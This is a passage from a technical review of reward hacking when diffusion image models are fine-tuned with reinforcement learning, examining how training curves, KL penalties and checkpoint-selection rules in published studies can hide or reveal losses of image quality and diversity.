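The curves for the HPS run stop at step 1,200, and Hong and colleagues explain that its metrics begin to collapse shortly afterwards. They chose this range after seeing the collapse, so the plot doesn't show it. Without their explanation, a reader might assume that they had simply trained this model for less time, since HPS and Aesthetic Score are still high at the last plotted step. The falling prompt-matching scores would look like a moderate sacrifice for more attractive pictures.

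The explanation leaves open whether HPS collapsed along with the other metrics. If it did, the late failure was a breakdown of training rather than reward hacking, because hacking requires the target reward to rise. The earlier decline in prompt matching would still count as hacking.

Another of their curves tracks the score from a detector they built for visible defects, such as duplicated limbs. None of the existing rewards meaningfully improved that score during training, which shows that training failed to remove the defects but not that it introduced them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates how faithful images are to reality, the smaller Janus-Pro model scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training with these rewards. By that measure, the defects were there from the start and hardly changed.

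Models with similar training curves can also end with different results. Hong and colleagues saw similar trends in Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Yet on WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, training on HPS raised the smaller model's overall score from 0.278 to 0.359 and lowered the larger model's from 0.469 to 0.451.

### Damage at high reward levels

Some researchers locate the decline by the target reward reached instead of the number of training steps. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduce SGPO, which uses the target reward only in the middle of sampling. It rewards early sampling steps for moving away from pure noise and late ones for staying close to the base model's image. They report that, with Aesthetic Score as the target, SGPO is largely robust to hacking below a score of 7, with minor degradation late in optimization.

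Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older base model that they use, starts at a score of 5.51. Their main table compares methods at a score near 6, only about a third of the way from 5.51 to 7, so it gives little evidence about the range in which SGPO begins to degrade. They also ran a rival group's method, TDPO, which was designed to prevent over-optimization, and report that its images stopped matching their prompts as its reward rose.

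Plotting against the target reward makes it easier to compare methods that learn at different speeds, but it compresses the end of a run. In the Gaussian example, the unpenalized run loses most of its remaining variance while its reward barely rises. This long decline would look like a sudden drop at the edge of a plot against reward, while a plot against training time would show that it was gradual and left plenty of time to stop.

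Yan and colleagues also trained SD3.5-M and FLUX on PickScore, and report better held-out scores than Flow-GRPO's on unseen prompts. These scores are from the end of training, so they can't show when either method began to decline. The paper also gives the training length as 360 epochs in one place and 240 in another.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) describes a similar problem late in training on a different task. The researchers use reinforcement learning to teach a fast "student" model to reproduce, in a few sampling steps, the images that a slower "teacher" makes in many. The reward is the similarity between the two images, as measured by frozen image-recognition networks. It keeps rising after image quality has stopped improving, so the researchers choose the training length using a held-out measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall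 statistics of generated images with those of a reference set.

The reward ignores any differences between images that the recognition network ignores. One suggested explanation for hacking is that the student drifts in these ignored directions once it has little left to gain from the differences the network can detect. Adding more networks leaves fewer differences undetected, but it helps only in some settings.

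### How a plot can hide the onset

Plotting only the target reward is the simplest way to hide a decline. Every GenEval and OCR run in *GRPO-Guard* would look successful on such a plot.

Smoothing can make a decline appear to start later than it did. Suppose a held-out score rises steadily and then falls at a quarter of that speed. An average over the latest 200 steps would keep rising for 160 steps after the true peak, and its own peak would be lower. Similarly, researchers who measure the score only every few hundred steps can tell only that the decline began somewhere between two measurements.

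A plot whose horizontal axis ends too early doesn't show the decline. The HPS run on Janus-Pro is a disclosed example, but a run that ends before its decline produces the same kind of plot without anyone having cut it. A held-out score that is still rising at the last checkpoint shows only that any peak would come later.

#### Scorers with a shared background

Even a complete held-out curve can fail to show a decline if the held-out scorer resembles the target reward. Hong and colleagues explain that PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the network that Aesthetic Score also uses. ImageReward also predicts human preferences but uses a different network, BLIP.

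In the *GRPO-Guard* run trained on PickScore, the gold score included one scorer built on the same network as the target and another that, like PickScore, predicts human preferences. When Yan and colleagues train on Aesthetic Score, their held-out PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score use the same encoder as the target. The three held-out scores in *Flow-DPPO* all derive from CLIP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent scorers. In that paper's runs with several rewards, the same three scores are also training targets, and only the prompts are new.

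Two scores that share an encoder don't always move together. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, Aesthetic Score rose with the target, but PickScore showed no consistent upward trend. A decline in a related scorer is still good evidence of damage, because what it shares with the target should delay the decline. A steady or rising score is less reliable evidence that the model is undamaged. GenEval and OCR rewards have less in common with preference scorers, so held-out preference curves are more informative in runs trained on those rewards.

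#### Why step counts do not transfer

The published curves can't support a figure for when hacking usually starts, such as 500 steps, because the amount of training in a step or epoch varies between experiments. Tighkhorshid and colleagues' ReDiF run used 3,200 generated images for 400 updates, an average of eight per update. *Flow-DPPO* generated 1,024 images per epoch, so about three of its epochs used as many images as the whole ReDiF run. Some of its experiments used each batch for two rounds of updates instead of one, which doubled the training on the same images in each epoch. Under that schedule, Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS levelled off or got worse.

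In the idealized model, tripling the learning rate also makes the peak occur in a third of the time. Real runs won't scale so neatly, because clipping and noisy updates also depend on the size of each step, but a higher learning rate should still make the peak occur earlier.

The gold score can fall at different rates under different rewards, even within one paper. In Wang and colleagues' SD3.5-M runs with Flow-GRPO, it fell 12% in 480 steps of training on OCR and 16% in 1,860 steps of training on GenEval. The 480-step OCR run is not directly comparable to the Flow-CPS run that collapsed at epoch 480, because the two differ in base model, reward, sampler and unit of training. A model that shows no decline after 1,000 steps in one paper may have been trained less than a model that shows a decline after 400 in another.

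## Experiments that vary the KL penalty

The *GRPO-Guard* runs had no KL penalty, so their falling gold scores don't show whether a penalty would have stopped the decline. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times and changing only β, the weight of the penalty. The results are easy to misread because β affects both how fast a model learns and how far it moves from the base model. Two runs of the same length with different β usually reach different rewards, and the run with the lower reward has had less opportunity to reward-hack.

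### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

Liu and colleagues write that KL regularization "is not empirically equivalent to early stopping", although in the idealized model a KL penalty is a form of early stopping. They base this on learning curves for Flow-GRPO on GenEval, OCR and PickScore, with and without the penalty. The penalty slows early training, but the penalized run eventually matches the high reward of the unpenalized run and keeps better image quality.

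The KL penalty must have produced different models, not only slowed training down. On GenEval, the runs with and without the penalty both finished at 0.95, but the DeQA image quality score was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it, compared with 4.07 for the base model. If the penalty had only slowed training, the penalized run would have passed through the same models as the KL-free run, and any two checkpoints with equal rewards would have had equal image quality.

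Equal final rewards don't mean the two runs changed the model equally, which weakens the comparison. GenEval accuracy cannot exceed 1, and a model can keep changing with further training after its score levels off at 0.95. If the KL-free run reached 0.95 early and training continued, its final checkpoint includes damage that early stopping would have avoided.

The Gaussian example shows the same pattern, even though its penalty is exactly equivalent to early stopping. At t = 30, the penalized and unpenalized runs have nearly equal target rewards, but the penalized run has more variance and a better true objective. Someone comparing only these endpoints might credit the penalty, but the unpenalized run passed through the same point much earlier.

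A better test would compare the penalized model with the KL-free checkpoint that first reached the same reward. If that checkpoint is already damaged, stopping early cannot replace the penalty. If it is just as good as the penalized model, the penalty has only made the run to that reward longer. The comparison needs several seeds and measures of both quality and diversity. Both runs should then continue well beyond the matched point, because the penalized model could still get worse with more training, which stopping early would prevent.

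Flow-GRPO's published curves meet only part of this test. They cover runs with and without the KL penalty, and the final scores compare models with nearly equal rewards. But the final scores and the discussion of the curves don't show how good the KL-free model was when it first reached 0.95, or how long each run continued after its reward levelled off. The paper reports one result per setting, with no spread across seeds. For PickScore, the penalty's main benefit was that different seeds kept producing different pictures, but the paper supports this only with sample images, not a diversity score.

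One detail in favour of Liu and colleagues' claim is that they report tuning β to keep the divergence from the base model small and nearly constant during training. In the idealized model, reward and divergence rise together, so a run that raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95 at constant divergence would not have followed the path that model predicts. But "nearly constant" is loose and could also describe a divergence that rose slowly.

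### Changing β at equal reward

Passaro and colleagues come closer to the test by comparing several values of β at the same reward. They trained SD3.5-M on GenEval with RAM, using three seeds for each β, and evaluated each run at its first checkpoint to reach a reward of 0.95. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds. The drift column gives the Fréchet distance between the fine-tuned and base models' images on GenEval prompts, computed with the Inception image-recognition network.

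| β | Steps to 0.95, by seed | DreamSim diversity, GenEval prompts | DreamSim diversity, DrawBench | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | 0.274 | – |
| 1 | 160, 100, 210 | 0.163 ± 0.021 | 0.193 ± 0.021 | 133 ± 16 |
| 2 | 160, 140, 130 | 0.170 ± 0.009 | 0.208 ± 0.006 | 117 ± 2 |
| 3 | 210, 180, 170 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.214 ± 0.010 | 113 ± 3 |
| 4 | Not every seed got there (mean 0.94) | – | – | – |

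If the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, the rows for β = 1, 2 and 3 would differ only by chance. Mean diversity rises with β, but the evidence is weak. Passaro and colleagues call two settings tied if their means differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations. By that rule, β = 3 gives higher diversity than β = 2 on GenEval prompts but ties with β = 1, whose results vary more across seeds. On DrawBench, all three settings tie for diversity.

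The benefit is also small compared with the loss of diversity. At β = 1, the model's diversity on GenEval prompts fell 0.139 below the base model's. Tripling the penalty recovered 0.021 of that, or about 15%, but the model had still lost 39% of its diversity by the time it reached 0.95. None of the penalties in this sweep that let every seed reach 0.95 came close to preserving the base model's diversity.

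The penalty had a clearer effect on consistency. At β = 1, drift varied far more between seeds than at β = 2 or 3, and the reward sometimes dipped by up to 0.037 before recovering. This fits the earlier suggestion that a penalty keeps random errors from accumulating, which early stopping can't do for a run of the same length.

#### The stronger evidence from OCR

Passaro and colleagues' OCR sweep gives Liu and colleagues' claim more support. At an OCR score of 0.96, diversity on the OCR prompts was 0.128 with β = 2, 0.185 with β = 4 and 0.192 with β = 5, compared with 0.258 for the base model. The stronger penalties preserved about half of the diversity that β = 2 lost. From β = 2 to β = 5, drift fell from 219 to 137 and ImageReward rose from 0.55 to 1.04, compared with 1.00 for the base model. These differences are much larger than the spread across seeds.

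So models with the same OCR score can be damaged to very different degrees depending on β, which is hard to explain if the penalty only slows training. However, the sweep has no run at β = 0, so it doesn't directly test training without a KL penalty. The difference in diversity also nearly disappears on DrawBench, where the three values of β give 0.245, 0.249 and 0.252.

#### Penalties that are too strong

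A stronger KL penalty isn't always safer. With β = 4 on GenEval, the target reward itself peaked between steps 170 and 240 in every seed and then declined, so this was a breakdown of training, not reward hacking. In the idealized model, a stronger penalty only makes the reward level off lower. This happened in OCR training, where the reward levelled off at 0.950 with β = 8 and at 0.923 with β = 12.

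On GenEval, all three seeds reached 0.96 only at β = 2, where mean diversity was 0.174. Some seeds at β = 1 and β = 3 also reached 0.96, so one unlucky run can decide whether a setting counts as successful. The OCR results are fragile in the same way, since every seed reached 0.96 at β = 2, 4 and 5 but not at β = 3.

### How a chosen β can pass for a property of the method

RAM's original training objective fixes β at 1. A researcher who used that setting would report that RAM reaches 0.95, with results that vary a lot between seeds. With β = 2, the same researcher would report a score of 0.96 and less variation between seeds.

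The choice of β matters even more when comparing methods. Passaro and colleagues propose several additions to RAM, one of which, DFR-MMD, gives images an extra reward for matching the base model's overall distribution. At a GenEval score of 0.95, its diversity is 0.200, which is 23% higher than RAM's at β = 1 but only 9% higher than at β = 3. If the paper had compared DFR-MMD only with RAM's original setting, readers would have credited the new method with a gain that comes mostly from a larger β. Passaro and colleagues avoid this by comparing DFR-MMD with RAM at every β that reached the threshold.

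Liu and colleagues also chose β for each reward in Flow-GRPO, using 0.04 for GenEval and OCR and 0.01 for PickScore, while keeping the other GRPO settings the same. They don't report the values they rejected. Their claim that the penalty prevents reward hacking therefore means only that, for each of three rewards, they found a β that gave good results at the end of their run. A developer with a new reward would still not know which β to use or how wide the range of safe values is.

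Searching for that β can also weaken the evidence. If developers try ten values and keep the one with the best ImageReward score, ImageReward is no longer a fully held-out metric. A different quality score, or at least new prompts, would give a fairer test.

A KL coefficient β means little outside its own training recipe. RAM's values of 1 to 5 are much larger than Flow-GRPO's 0.04, but RAM also multiplies the advantage by 100, and the two methods weight noise levels differently. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes how strong a given β is.

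### GARDO and moving reference models

A KL penalty slows learning. In one experiment, *GARDO* trained SD3.5-M for 2,000 steps to draw a requested number of objects. Accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with β = 0.01 and 0.41 with β = 0.04. The GARDO method aims to recover that speed without bringing back reward hacking by changing the usual training procedure in three ways.

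GARDO first restricts the KL penalty to images whose reward looks unreliable. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that scores lower on the target reward, then subtracts the average of the corresponding shares for Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. A large difference means that the target reward ranks the image much higher than the other two scorers do. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the largest differences, and GARDO adjusts that percentage during training.

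GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps without a replacement. The researchers argue that a fixed reference increasingly holds back a model that has already improved on it.

Finally, the method multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so only good images get a bonus for differing from the others.

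#### What a moving reference hides

When the reference model is replaced during training, the KL curve shows how far the fine-tuned model has moved since the last replacement. This KL can stay small even as the model moves far from the base model.

A 2,000-step run with a replacement at least every 100 steps has at least 20 stretches. Suppose the KL divergence reaches 0.0001 in each of 20 stretches. If every stretch moved a given step's centre by the same amount in the same direction, the total distance would be 20 times as large. The KL divergence from the base model grows with the square of that distance, so it would be 400 times as large, or 0.04. If the stretches went in unrelated directions, the KL divergence from the base model would be about 20 times as large, or 0.002. In both cases the recorded KL would never rise above 0.0001. The stretches could also partly cancel out, and the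 recorded curve doesn't show which of these cases occurred.

In the idealized model, a penalty with a moving reference slows the growth of the tilt strength s but does not limit it. With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, s can never exceed 10. If the reference is replaced every 10 units of time, each stretch adds about 6.3 to s, so s passes 10 during the second stretch. In the Gaussian example, the variance at t = 30 is 0.050 with the moving reference, compared with 0.095 with a fixed reference and 0.032 with no penalty. With further training, the variance under the moving reference falls towards zero.

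That calculation leaves out GARDO's selective penalty and its diversity bonus, and the bonus in particular could prevent the collapse. But it shows that the KL penalty no longer guarantees a stopping point. The KL loss that *GARDO* plots is relative to the moving reference, so it cannot show how far the model has moved from the base model. Recording that distance should be fairly easy, because GARDO trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and switching them off restores the base model.

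Other methods use moving references too. DiffusionNFT, a newer method that trains on the model's own finished images, pulls the model towards a recent copy of itself, and its released code adds only a very weak pull towards the base model. AWM, a related method, uses a running average of the current model as its reference in its main experiments. When Passaro and colleagues trained both to about 0.95 on GenEval, diversity was 0.109 for DiffusionNFT and 0.095 for AWM. Every RAM setting that reached 0.95 used a fixed reference and had a diversity of at least 0.163. The moving reference may not be the cause of the lower diversity, because the methods differ in other ways and Passaro and colleagues trained DiffusionNFT and AWM with only one seed each.

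#### How well GARDO did

*GARDO* reports results on GenEval after 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is a newer human-preference score. The diversity measure is the average distance between images' features from DINOv3, an image-recognition network.

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
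| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalized run's reward with far less damage, though it scored slightly below the base model on PickScore and HPSv3. The run with the ordinary penalty kept better preference scores but had reached a reward of only 0.81, and the table doesn't show what those scores would have been at 0.95.

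The diversity result needs some caution because GARDO's training bonus directly rewarded spreading images apart in DINOv3 features, the same features the researchers used to measure diversity. Measuring diversity with a different network would give a more independent check. Aesthetic Score and ImageReward aren't fully independent either, since GARDO uses them to select which images to penalize.

### Prevention or delay

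A penalty prevents reward hacking if quality and diversity stabilize at an acceptable level as training continues. It only delays hacking if they keep falling but the run ends before they become unacceptable. These cases can look identical at a single checkpoint, so the most useful results in *GARDO* are from two experiments that have results for the same method at two training lengths.

| Training run | Steps | Target reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
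|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| DiffusionNFT with β = 0.04 | 400 | GenEval 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| DiffusionNFT with β = 0.04 | 1,200 | GenEval 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO with β = 0.04 | 600 | OCR 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO with β = 0.04 | 1,400 | OCR 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 400 steps, the penalized DiffusionNFT model had better preference scores, HPSv3 and PickScore, than the base model. Someone who stopped there and looked only at those scores could have reported that the penalty prevented hacking. By 1,200 steps both scores had dropped, and PickScore was below its starting value. The penalty did slow the damage, because without it HPSv3 had already fallen to 5.66 at 400 steps, when GenEval had reached 0.94. It is unknown whether the penalty would eventually have stopped the damage.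 Diversity, by contrast, fell by more than a third in the first 400 steps and then barely changed.

GARDO's longer OCR run is harder to interpret. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, OCR accuracy improved by 0.04, while PickScore, HPSv3, GenEval, Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and diversity all fell. CLIP score stayed the same. Each change is small, and the paper doesn't report variation across seeds. The results could reflect either a slow decline or a model that had nearly stopped changing. A third measurement at 3,000 steps would be more informative than a more precise measurement at 1,400.

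Comparing runs of a fixed length can also make a KL penalty seem to limit accuracy more than it does. In the counting experiment, the model trained with β = 0.04 had an accuracy of 0.41 after 2,000 steps. This may be the highest accuracy that the penalty allows, or the model may still have been improving. Liu and colleagues found that penalized runs catch up if they train for longer, which is a reason to suspect that the model was still improving.

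#### What a report needs to include

To tell whether a KL penalty prevented reward hacking or only delayed it, readers need to know β and anything that changes its effective strength, such as the scale of the advantage and whether the method divides by the standard deviation. They also need to know which values of β the researchers tried, which scores they used to choose one, and what happened at the neighbouring values. A penalty that works at β = 0.04 but fails at 0.03 and 0.05 is much less dependable than one that works from 0.01 to 0.1.

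A paper should report the KL divergence from the original base model over the whole run, even if training uses a moving reference, because it can reveal changes that don't show up in the reward. In the Gaussian example, the unpenalized run's divergence rises from 1.87 at t = 5 to 3.11 at t = 30, although its reward has almost levelled off. The penalized run's divergence is 2.36 at t = 30 and can never exceed 2.40. A flat divergence curve is good evidence that the model has stopped changing only if quality and diversity are flat too, since a model can change while its divergence from the base model stays the same.

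Finally, a report should give the number of steps the run continued after the target reward levelled off, along with held-out scores and diversity during that period. The idealized model can be used to estimate roughly how long is enough. If a penalized run takes 20% longer than a KL-free run to reach the same reward, it has completed only about 31% of its eventual tilt. If it takes twice as long, it has completed about 80%. Real runs won't follow these figures closely, but if the penalty has barely slowed training, the run has probably been too short to show whether the penalty can stop the model from drifting.

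## How studies choose the checkpoint they report

A training run produces many checkpoints, but a results table usually covers only one, and which one is reported can determine whether the run looks reward-hacked. For example, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* trained a model on CLIP score alone and measured it every 100 steps with three other scorers. ICT, like CLIP, rates how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table shows changes relative to the original model.

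| Steps | CLIP (target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Researchers who reported step 200 could say that the target reward, the CLIP score, rose 3.4% with almost no downside. At step 400 they would have to report a 4.4% fall in HP. Between steps 300 and 400, the CLIP score gained less than one more percentage point, while HP lost more than three. In the paper's own tests, HP agreed with people's choices 88% of the time, compared with 60% for CLIP. Flow-GRPO raises the same problem of choosing a checkpoint, but the step counts don't carry over to it because this training method passes the reward's gradient straight back into the model instead of using GRPO.

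### What each selection rule favours

Even when a study reports the last checkpoint, the result depends on when someone decided to end the run. In the CLIP example, the last checkpoint has the lowest HP score, but if the computing budget had run out at step 200, the last checkpoint would have been nearly undamaged. Researchers can also stop a run when it starts to look bad and then report its last checkpoint. Hong and colleagues disclosed that they had cut off a curve for this reason, but readers can't count on such disclosure.

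Choosing the checkpoint with the best target reward also gives step 400. This rule favours heavily optimized models, so it is a fairly demanding test for reward hacking if the paper also reports held-out scores and diversity. The rule overstates the target reward, because the best score is partly luck.

When researchers choose a checkpoint by a held-out metric, the result depends on the metric. Step 400 is again the best checkpoint on ICT. On HP, no trained checkpoint beats the original model, and the best of them is step 100, where the target reward has barely changed. The metric used to choose the checkpoint is also no longer fully held out, just as when researchers use one to choose β. And a model can score well on a held-out metric and still lose variety, as the Gaussian example showed.

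A fixed budget gives every method the same number of updates or computing hours. This is a sensible way to measure what a developer gets from a given amount of training, but it can make a slow method look safe. Suppose another method followed exactly the same path as the CLIP run at half the speed. At step 400, its HP would be down 0.05%, as the CLIP run's was at step 200, instead of 4.38%. In a table of results at step 400, the slower method would appear to resist reward hacking, although it would do the same damage by step 800.

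Training in stages makes a budget harder to interpret. A developer might train a model on preference scores for 150 updates, switch to GenEval for 200, and finish with 30 on text rendering, using a KL penalty only in the last stage. Reporting 380 updates and one value of β would hide that 350 of them had no penalty. Each stage also starts from the final weights of the previous one, so the developer has chosen three stopping points. If held-out scores guided those choices, the run's last checkpoint is also a selected checkpoint.

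Reporting the first checkpoint to reach a threshold stops slow methods from looking safer than fast ones, but the researchers still have to choose the threshold. In the CLIP example, a threshold of +3% would select step 200, and one of +6% would select step 300, where the loss in HP is 20 times as large.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint is therefore part of the method. If someone copies a paper's training recipe but stops at a different point, the paper's evidence about reward hacking may not apply to the resulting model.

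### Why the best of twenty looks too good

Every measured score contains some chance error because it comes from a limited number of prompts and seeds. If researchers measure 20 equally good checkpoints, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With five checkpoints the excess is 1.16 standard errors, and with 50 it is 2.25.

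The GenEval test set in Passaro and colleagues' experiments has 2,212 prompts. If the true score is 0.95 and the prompts are independent, one measurement has a standard error of at most about 0.005. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would then score about 0.009 above its true score, which is nearly the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.96. On a test set of 256 prompts, it would score about 0.025 too high.

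Real checkpoints from one run give a smaller excess, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and researchers usually test them on the same prompts. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, it falls from 1.87 to 0.93 standard errors.

Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. Choosing by target reward also favours a late, heavily optimized model, and fresh prompts do not change that. If the new method had 20 checkpoints to choose from and its rivals had only one each, fresh prompts help only if the researchers retest every method on them.

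### Stopping by eye

Some researchers decide when to stop training by looking at the images. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this practice to two earlier methods, DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, and AlignProp, which passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. They write that both methods stop early to avoid over-optimization and rely on "interactive inspection", which makes them hard to scale.

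People inspecting images can notice broken hands and duplicated limbs that automatic scorers miss. But if researchers stop training as soon as the images look wrong, the reported model will look fine almost by definition, which supports a claim about that checkpoint but provides very little evidence about the method. The judgement is also hard to repeat unless the researchers record how many images they viewed, whether they knew which model had made them, and what they counted as damage. A person who looks at only one image per prompt cannot detect homogenization among images for the same prompt.

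*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* automates the inspection. The researchers collected images from the early stages of collapse under each reward and had a vision-language model summarize the warning signs. During training, GPT-4o checks for those signs at fixed intervals. If it finds them, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 samples they had labelled. That is good agreement, but the agent's examples came from known kinds of collapse, and it may do worse on an unfamiliar kind. When training collapses and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, a training curve drawn only from the branch that was kept would show steady progress and leave out the collapse.

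For the rival methods, the paper reports the "best checkpoint", but its description of them in the main text doesn't say which score determines the best. This choice favors the rivals, so the new method's better results are more convincing than if the rivals had been tested after collapsing. However, the results table doesn't show that any of them collapsed. Readers can see this only in a separate plot, where the models trained on a single reward collapse quickly. In the table, the model trained only on HP beat the original on all four scorers in 13.7% of cases and lost on all four in 4.1%, compared with 17.1% and 2.4% for the new method.

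### What the published studies did

The studies in the table below differ in how they chose the models or curves they report. The last column lists the measurements each study repeated during training or at several reward levels.

| Study | Where the reported results come from | Repeated measurements |
|---|---|---|
| *GRPO-Guard* | After 1,860 steps on GenEval and 480 on OCR for SD3.5-M, with no KL penalty | PickScore as a held-out metric |
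| *Flow-DPPO* | End of training | PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score |
| *GARDO* | After 2,000 steps on GenEval; after 600 and 1,400 on OCR, with β = 0.04 | Held-out scores and diversity at both OCR lengths |
| Hong and colleagues | About 3,000 steps for most rewards; the HPS curves stop at 1,200, before a collapse | Held-out scores |
| Tighkhorshid and colleagues | Training length chosen with FID, a held-out measure | FID |
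| Zhang and colleagues | Sample images at an Aesthetic Score of about 7 | Held-out preference scores at a range of target rewards |
| Yan and colleagues | Aesthetic Score near 6 for Stable Diffusion v1.5; equal numbers of epochs for SD3.5-M and FLUX | Held-out evaluation at a range of target rewards |
| Passaro and colleagues | First checkpoint to reach 0.95 or 0.96, with β from 1 to 6 | ImageReward and DreamSim diversity every 30 steps for one setting |

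Comparing diversity or quality scores from different rows means comparing selection rules as well as methods. A model taken after 1,860 steps has had much more opportunity to deteriorate than one taken when it first reached a threshold. This is a reason to prefer comparisons in which one group applies the same rule to every method.

### Comparing models at the same reward

Passaro and colleagues measure the target reward every 10 training steps on the task's full set of test prompts. For each training seed, they take the first checkpoint that reaches the threshold. They count a setting as successful only if all three of its seeds reach it within a fixed computing budget of 288 GPU hours for GenEval and 144 for OCR.

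They then generate 64 images for each of 256 prompts from the task's test set and 256 prompts from DrawBench. Every model starts from the same 64 noise seeds. To measure diversity, they pass the images through DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, and compare all 2,016 pairs of images for each prompt. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features, so identical images score 0.

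The protocol also guards against crediting a method for doing well on a score it trained on. One of the group's own methods uses a version of DreamSim as an extra reward, so the main comparison uses a different version, built on another image encoder. If a method trained with the same encoder that a score uses, or a closely related one, that score counts as neither a win nor a loss for the method.

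The rule for declaring a winner is less strict, requiring only that the means differ by more than the larger standard deviation. With three seeds per setting and normally distributed results, two identical settings would still differ by that much about 21% of the time, so a single win is weak evidence. A consistent pattern across several measures and tasks is better evidence, though measures taken from the same three runs are not independent.

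### Earlier methods at a GenEval score of 0.95

Passaro and colleagues also measured one checkpoint for each of several earlier methods. They trained RSM, AWM and a version of DiffusionNFT that uses only the GenEval reward themselves, with the released code. They used the released models for Flow-GRPO and for a version of DiffusionNFT trained on several rewards. The speeds in the last column come from the methods' own papers and other published comparisons.

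| Model | GenEval | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Diversity, DrawBench | Drift, GenEval prompts | ImageReward, DrawBench | Training speed (Flow-GRPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.302 | 0.274 | – | 0.859 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.155 | 0.189 | 114 | 1.013 | 1 |
| RSM | 0.94 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 133 | 0.838 | 6.25 |
| AWM | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.132 | 159 | 0.573 | 8 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 144 | 1.091 | 24 |
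| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.94 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 145 | 1.457 | 2.28 |

On GenEval prompts, the Flow-GRPO model lost 49% of the base model's diversity and the DiffusionNFT model lost 64%. On DrawBench, they lost 31% and 48%. With the other version of DreamSim, the losses on GenEval prompts were similar, at 45% and 63%.

Some of this loss of diversity may be harmless. The base model fails many GenEval prompts, and it isn't clear how much of its diversity came from the varied failures that Zhang and Liu describe.

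ImageReward scores do not reveal the loss of diversity. Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT both score higher than the base model. DiffusionNFT scores higher than Flow-GRPO, so researchers who used ImageReward to choose between these two checkpoints would pick the less diverse one. The version trained on several rewards has by far the highest ImageReward score, but its training rewards included closely related preference scores. It also has the lowest diversity on DrawBench, so adding rewards did not preserve diversity in this case.

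A shorter training run also does not necessarily damage the model less, at least across different methods. The Flow-GRPO model took the longest to train but drifted least from the base model. DiffusionNFT reached the threshold about 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO and drifted further.

#### What this means for Flow-GRPO's claim

The original Flow-GRPO paper reports very little reward hacking. The released GenEval model's preference scores mostly support this. ImageReward rose on both sets of prompts, and PickScore on DrawBench was almost unchanged, at 0.862 compared with 0.863 for the base model. However, the model lost nearly half its diversity on GenEval prompts, which does not fit the claim if reward hacking includes homogenization.

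The result is weaker evidence about the KL penalty, because Passaro and colleagues identify the exact revision of the released model but don't give the penalty weight, β, used to train it. If Liu and colleagues trained it with their reported GenEval setting of 0.04, the penalty still allowed a large loss of diversity. If they trained it without a penalty, its diversity isn't evidence about what the penalty can do.

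The comparison may also be unfair to Flow-GRPO, because its released model was not chosen by the threshold rule and may have kept training long after its score levelled off.

Small differences in the table mean little with only one run per method. RAM's diversity on GenEval prompts varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.021, depending on β. The difference of 0.013 between Flow-GRPO and RSM is within that range. The difference of 0.046 between Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT is more than twice the largest of these standard deviations, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is unknown how much either method varies between seeds.

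### What a threshold leaves out

A comparison at the first checkpoint to reach 0.95 doesn't measure what happens later in training. In a separate plot of OCR training, Passaro and colleagues show a run with β = 1 in which the target reward peaked and then collapsed. That run had only one seed and is not part of the main comparison. If a run reaches 0.95 on its way to such a peak, the protocol records a success despite the later collapse.

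Further training does not always damage the model. With RAM at β = 2, runs took an average of 143 steps to reach 0.95 on GenEval and 210 to reach 0.96. Between those points, mean diversity on GenEval prompts went from 0.170 to 0.174, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. This is some evidence that another 67 steps do little harm, but it doesn't show what another 1,000 would do.

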